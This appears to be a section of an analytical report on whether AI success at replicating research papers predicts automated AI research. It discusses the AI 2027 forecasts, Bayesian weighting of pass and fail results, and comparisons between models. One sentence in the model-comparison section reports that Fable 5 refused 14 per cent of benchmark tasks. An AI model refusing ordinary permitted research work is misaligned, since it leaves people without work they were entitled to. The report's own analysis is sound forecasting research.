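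## What forecasters may conclude from success or failure at replication

Until researchers score many projects that agents both propose and carry out, forecasters have to estimate research ability from other evidence. For example, the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, starts from a test that agents could already take and adds time for what the test leaves out.

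### From a benchmark to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) call this method "benchmarks and gaps" in *Timelines Forecast*, where they use it to predict when a *superhuman coder* will arrive. An AI company with such a system could use 5 per cent of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run.

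Their benchmark was RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks such as making training code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far and used it to predict that agents would match roughly the best human results from eight hours of work sometime in 2026. They then listed the gaps that would remain between such an agent and a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same. The table gives their median estimates.

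| What RE-Bench leaves out | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large programs | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Much lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
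| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only rough, because medians of skewed estimates do not add up exactly. But they show how much of the forecast depends on judgement. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same prediction for when agents would master RE-Bench, yet this method gave a median date of 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch.

Forecasters disagreed most about work without ready-made tests, the kind of work closest to original research. RE-Bench lets an agent check its score at any time. FutureSearch pointed out that agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and that agents might therefore do much worse without a score to check.

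Research taste is missing from the list because a superhuman coder does not need it. It is needed at the next stage, which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) call the *superhuman AI researcher* in *Takeoff Forecast*. Such a system can do the whole job of the best human researcher, faster and in many copies. They gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be one, or nearly one. If it was not, they thought people working without AI would need about four years to close the gap.

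However, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that superhuman coders would make progress 5 times faster at first and 25 times faster by the end of the stage. At a constant factor of 5, four years of work would take just under ten months. With the factor rising, their simulation gave a median of 0.3 years, or less than four months.

The short final stage therefore depends on the assumption that faster coding also helps AI acquire research taste faster. If agents learn taste mainly from how whole projects turn out, and much of each project's time goes to waiting for compute, the four years would shrink much less. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for some of this doubt by giving a 30 per cent chance that the gap would be a scientific problem that better engineering alone could not solve.

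### Where a replication score would fit

A replication benchmark could replace RE-Bench as the starting point for a forecast. Replication tasks take longer than those in RE-Bench and give the agent no running score, so an agent that mastered them would already have partly closed the gaps in handling long projects and working without feedback. It would still have to become cheaper and faster and learn to work inside a company's own systems. The forecast for the later stage, from coder to researcher, would hardly change.

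Replication might also shorten that stage by serving as training. Kokotajlo and Lifland list "replicate this paper" among the tasks that could teach a coder the skills it lacks, along with predicting an experiment's result before it runs and picking out the most promising research of the past six months. Falck and colleagues made an early test of the idea by training Faraday, which improved the agent's decisions within replication tasks. Predicting which research will succeed is closer to the missing skill, since the agent has to compare projects.

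A critic in *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that benchmarks-and-gaps forecasts have a poor record because people misjudge which abilities a job requires and discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A respondent answers that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job, but concedes that people once made this mistake about chess. A similar surprise has already occurred in replication, where agents that could write most of a paper's code still failed to get its results.

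Developers can also train agents on any task that has a score, so the abilities that benchmarks measure probably improve faster than those they don't. A forecaster who assumes that both improve at the same rate will expect automated research too early.

### How the forecasters changed their minds

By May 2025, Lifland had moved the median date he got from this method to 2030. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replaced the method in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of the coding tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take people. It then treats research taste as a separate stage. The new median date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old one, more because of changes to the model than new evidence about AI.

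AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI companies' revenue and the speed-up AI gives their programmers as evidence in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They preferred the speed-up, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automated coding.

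The largest change came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, close to 2<sup>0.8</sup>. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent in even their most aggressive model.

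These forecasters' views on the pace of AI have changed considerably. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75. By November, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

None of the December, August or November forecasts relied mainly on replication scores. This is reasonable, because a forecaster who can measure how much AI speeds up real research has less need for a test that gives only indirect evidence of it. But the speed-up formula shows that faster engineering alone could produce a gain of this size.

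The November forecast nevertheless infers AI's research taste from METR's estimate. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the estimate, AI in the typical one already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. If most of the acceleration came from engineering, the inferred level of taste is too high and the predicted date is too early. A sharp rise in replication scores with little change on tests of taste would suggest that engineering explains the acceleration.

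### What a pass and a failure are worth

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how far a replication result should change a forecast. All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new system can do original research. A system that can do it passes a replication test with probability 0.9. A system that cannot do it still passes with probability 0.6, because engineering skill is often enough. After a pass, the chance that the system can do original research is

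(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18/0.66 ≈ 27 per cent

After a failure, it is

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.02/0.34 ≈ 6 per cent

The failure is stronger evidence than the success, because systems that cannot do original research are four times as likely to fail as systems that can, while capable systems are 1.5 times as likely to pass. The next table varies the pass rate of systems that cannot do original research and keeps the other numbers the same.

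| Pass rate of systems that cannot do original research | Chance after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, both kinds of system pass equally often, so neither a pass nor a failure changes the forecast. Real tests probably move down this table over time, because as developers improve their agents' engineering, more systems pass without being able to do original research. A pass therefore becomes weaker evidence of that ability.

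A failure is strong evidence against a system's research ability only if capable systems nearly always pass. They may not, since people with research training left most of the work on PaperBench undone after 48 hours. Suppose capable systems pass a strict test with probability 0.3 and others with probability 0.1. A failure then lowers the forecaster's probability that the system is capable only from 20 to 16 per cent, while a pass raises it to 43 per cent. Forecasters learn more from failures on an easy test and more from passes on a very hard one.

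Failures can also have causes that are easy to fix. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 machine learning papers from NeurIPS 2025, along with any released code, data and trained models. The best agent reproduced 41 per cent of the papers that came with all three, while the best result for papers without code was 15 per cent. Yet failed attempts used only 29 per cent of their computing budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

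Three of the four agents used openly available models, and the test did not include the strongest commercial models, so these scores do not show the limit of what AI can do. The mistakes are still informative. If an agent neglects to compare its work with a published answer, the same neglect would do more harm in original research, where it would have to devise its own checks. But if better instructions would fix the problem, the failure is weak evidence about the model's ability.

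Replication scores matter for safety policy because a company may treat a low score as reassurance. Starace and colleagues proposed using PaperBench in the safety frameworks of three leading companies, and OpenAI has tested a model with a shorter version. A low score is reassuring only if a dangerous system would probably have scored higher with the same time limit and software. A high score is a reason to run more direct tests.

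A shadow evaluation might be such a test. If capable systems passed one half the time and other systems only 5 per cent of the time, a single pass would raise the forecast probability that a system is capable from 20 to 71 per cent.

### Original results without replication

Many people treat replication as a requirement for original work. Salunkhe and colleagues mention this view, and *PAPERBENCHX* opens with the principle that AI should be able to reproduce known science before people trust it to discover more. This is a sensible rule about trust, but there is evidence against the claim that AI must be able to replicate known work before it can do original work. In 2026 AI systems proved major theorems, while the best agent on PaperBenchX fully reproduced only 14 per cent of its experiments.

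The two results come from very different fields. Of PaperBenchX's 12 research areas, three concern radio equipment such as antennas and filters, and five concern photonics, the use of light in devices such as optical circuits. The other four are computational chemistry, computational materials science, computational biology, and robotics. PaperBenchX does not cover mathematics or machine learning research in general. Most tasks require specialised simulation software. Average scores ranged from 34 per cent for radio filters to 84 per cent for materials science. An expert had already completed every experiment within the resource limits, so the tasks were possible.

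Agents earned about 62 per cent of the credit for building and running simulations, but only 43 per cent for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80 per cent on both building and running, only 53 counted as full reproductions.

A small slip can spoil hours of good work. *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！* (黄, 2026), a Chinese news article on the benchmark, describes GPT-6 Astra's attempt to reproduce a set of eight antennas for a mobile phone. Astra ran two simulations successfully, and some of the results met the requirements. But it had entered a key dimension in a settings file without applying it to the simulated antenna, so the software correctly calculated the behaviour of the wrong design.

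Mathematicians can catch the equivalent mistake easily. If an agent writes its proof in the formal language Lean, a program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. This makes unreliable agents much more useful. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem would score 1 per cent on a benchmark that allowed one attempt, but it has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts, and the checker would identify the correct proof.

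Experiments offer no such filter. Suppose an agent tests 500 ideas, of which 5 are good, and its experiments detect every good idea but also wrongly favour 5 per cent of the bad ones. About 25 of its 30 apparent successes will be false. Testing more ideas produces more good ones but also more false successes, and separating them requires paying for further experiments.

Even in mathematics, checking proofs covers only part of the work. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, with Lean versions of some of the proofs. According to 黄, the company warned that it had verified the results to different degrees and that some of the informal ones might contain errors. Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is interesting, or whether the formal statement means what its author intended. When an AI solves a famous open problem, mathematicians have already chosen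 the question and recognised its importance, so the AI only has to find the answer.

The theorems therefore refute the claim that AI must master replication before it can produce any original result. They are much weaker evidence that an agent could skip that step in experimental machine learning, where someone has to run an experiment to find out whether an idea works. An agent might skip it only in parts of AI research where checks are easy and reliable, such as making a program faster without changing its output.

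### Prediction through general capability

Replication scores might predict research ability even if replication and research require few of the same skills. Models that improve at one demanding kind of work usually improve at others, because developers train them on more data with better methods. Lifland and Jurkovic accounted for this correlation in their forecast by assuming that if one gap proved hard to close, the others probably would too.

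Halstead applies the same reasoning in the other direction in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Opus 5 had matched human experts in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Halstead took this as a sign that human-level coding was also nearer than he had thought.

This reply is persuasive when a forecaster compares models from different years. But almost everything about AI models has improved with time, so two scores can rise together without one giving much information about the other. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability among children of all ages, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it predicts very little among children in the same class. To give a forecaster more information than a model's release date does, a replication score would have to show which of several equally recent models is the better researcher.

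Three models took both PaperBenchX and two tests closer to original work, so a first, very rough comparison is possible. In one of these tests, the speedrun, agents tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. In the other, agents wrote papers on unpublished follow-up projects that scientists had proposed.

| Model | Credit on PaperBenchX | Gap to human speedrun record closed | Follow-up papers that passed every integrity check |
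|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% | 82% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 36% | 6 of 15 |
| Opus 5 | 53% | 54% | 0 of 15 |

The models' ranking on PaperBenchX matches neither of the other two rankings, but a comparison of three models with such similar scores is weak evidence. Fable 5's results are also hard to interpret, because it refused 14 per cent of the PaperBenchX tasks and received Opus 5's scores for them, and because Anthropic has limited its abilities in AI research. A proper study would need many more models, with a wide range of scores within each generation. Such a study may also become harder to do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

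Training on replication itself would weaken the prediction further, because a high score may then reflect the training more than the broad ability that used to produce high scores. Faraday beat much larger models at replication after hundreds of rounds of practice on such tasks, but this does not make it more capable in general. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to replication scores from models that have not practiced it specifically.

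### Progress on known metrics

Forecasters who care mainly about the speed of AI progress may not need to measure originality, because much of that progress may consist of improving known metrics, such as a model's loss or the cost of running it. In the speedrun, agents made large gains by combining ideas already in the literature. Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise expected superhuman coders to make progress five times faster while people still chose the research directions. If they are right, agents could transform the field before being able to do original research, and replication scores would be fairly direct evidence of how soon that transformation will come.

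The best support for this reply is METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. But as Lorica notes, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the gain may be smaller on messier real-world work.

Agents still need ideas when they have a known metric to improve. The agents in InnovationEval had a score to raise but found nothing comparable to the human method. Suppose existing ideas can improve a model by 8 points, then 4, then 2, with each gain half the last. Agents may collect these gains very quickly, but the total will not exceed 16 points until someone has a new idea. Nobody knows how near such a limit is, and the literature may contain enough untested combinations of ideas to keep agents busy for years.

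People have to notice when a metric stops being worth improving. But whether agents can do original research is a separate question from whether they can speed research up. A forecaster can reasonably expect agents with high replication scores to bring faster progress for a time, and remain unsure whether they will ever open a new line of research.

### Which inferences hold

The table sorts the main inferences that a forecaster might draw.

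| Inference | Status | Reason, or evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that reliably replicates papers without the authors' code can do much of the engineering in similar new projects | Supported | Replication requires this work in full, and agents given unpublished questions also managed it |
| Rising scores for full replication should bring forward the expected date of automated research engineering | Supported | The tasks are longer than those in RE-Bench and give the agent less feedback |
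| An agent that keeps failing, with ample time and good software, is not ready to run experimental projects alone in that field | Supported | Its own projects would offer even less guidance than a published paper |
| An agent that scores 90 per cent on replication is 90 per cent of the way to original research | Unsupported | The score leaves out the choice of question and the decision to abandon a project |
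| Low scores on simulation papers show that AI cannot produce original results | Unsupported | AI has proved major theorems, with the help of cheap checks |
| A low score under a short time limit shows that a system could not speed up AI research | Unsupported | Trained researchers also score low, and agents often stop early |
| The better replicator of two recent models is the better original researcher | Depends on further evidence | Scores on both kinds of work for many models of the same generation |
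| Agents that master replication will make AI progress several times faster | Depends on further evidence | The share of time spent on engineering, the supply of compute and the gains left in known methods |
| Practice at replication gives agents better judgement about which questions to study | Depends on further evidence | Tests on open questions before and after training, compared with equal practice at other long tasks |
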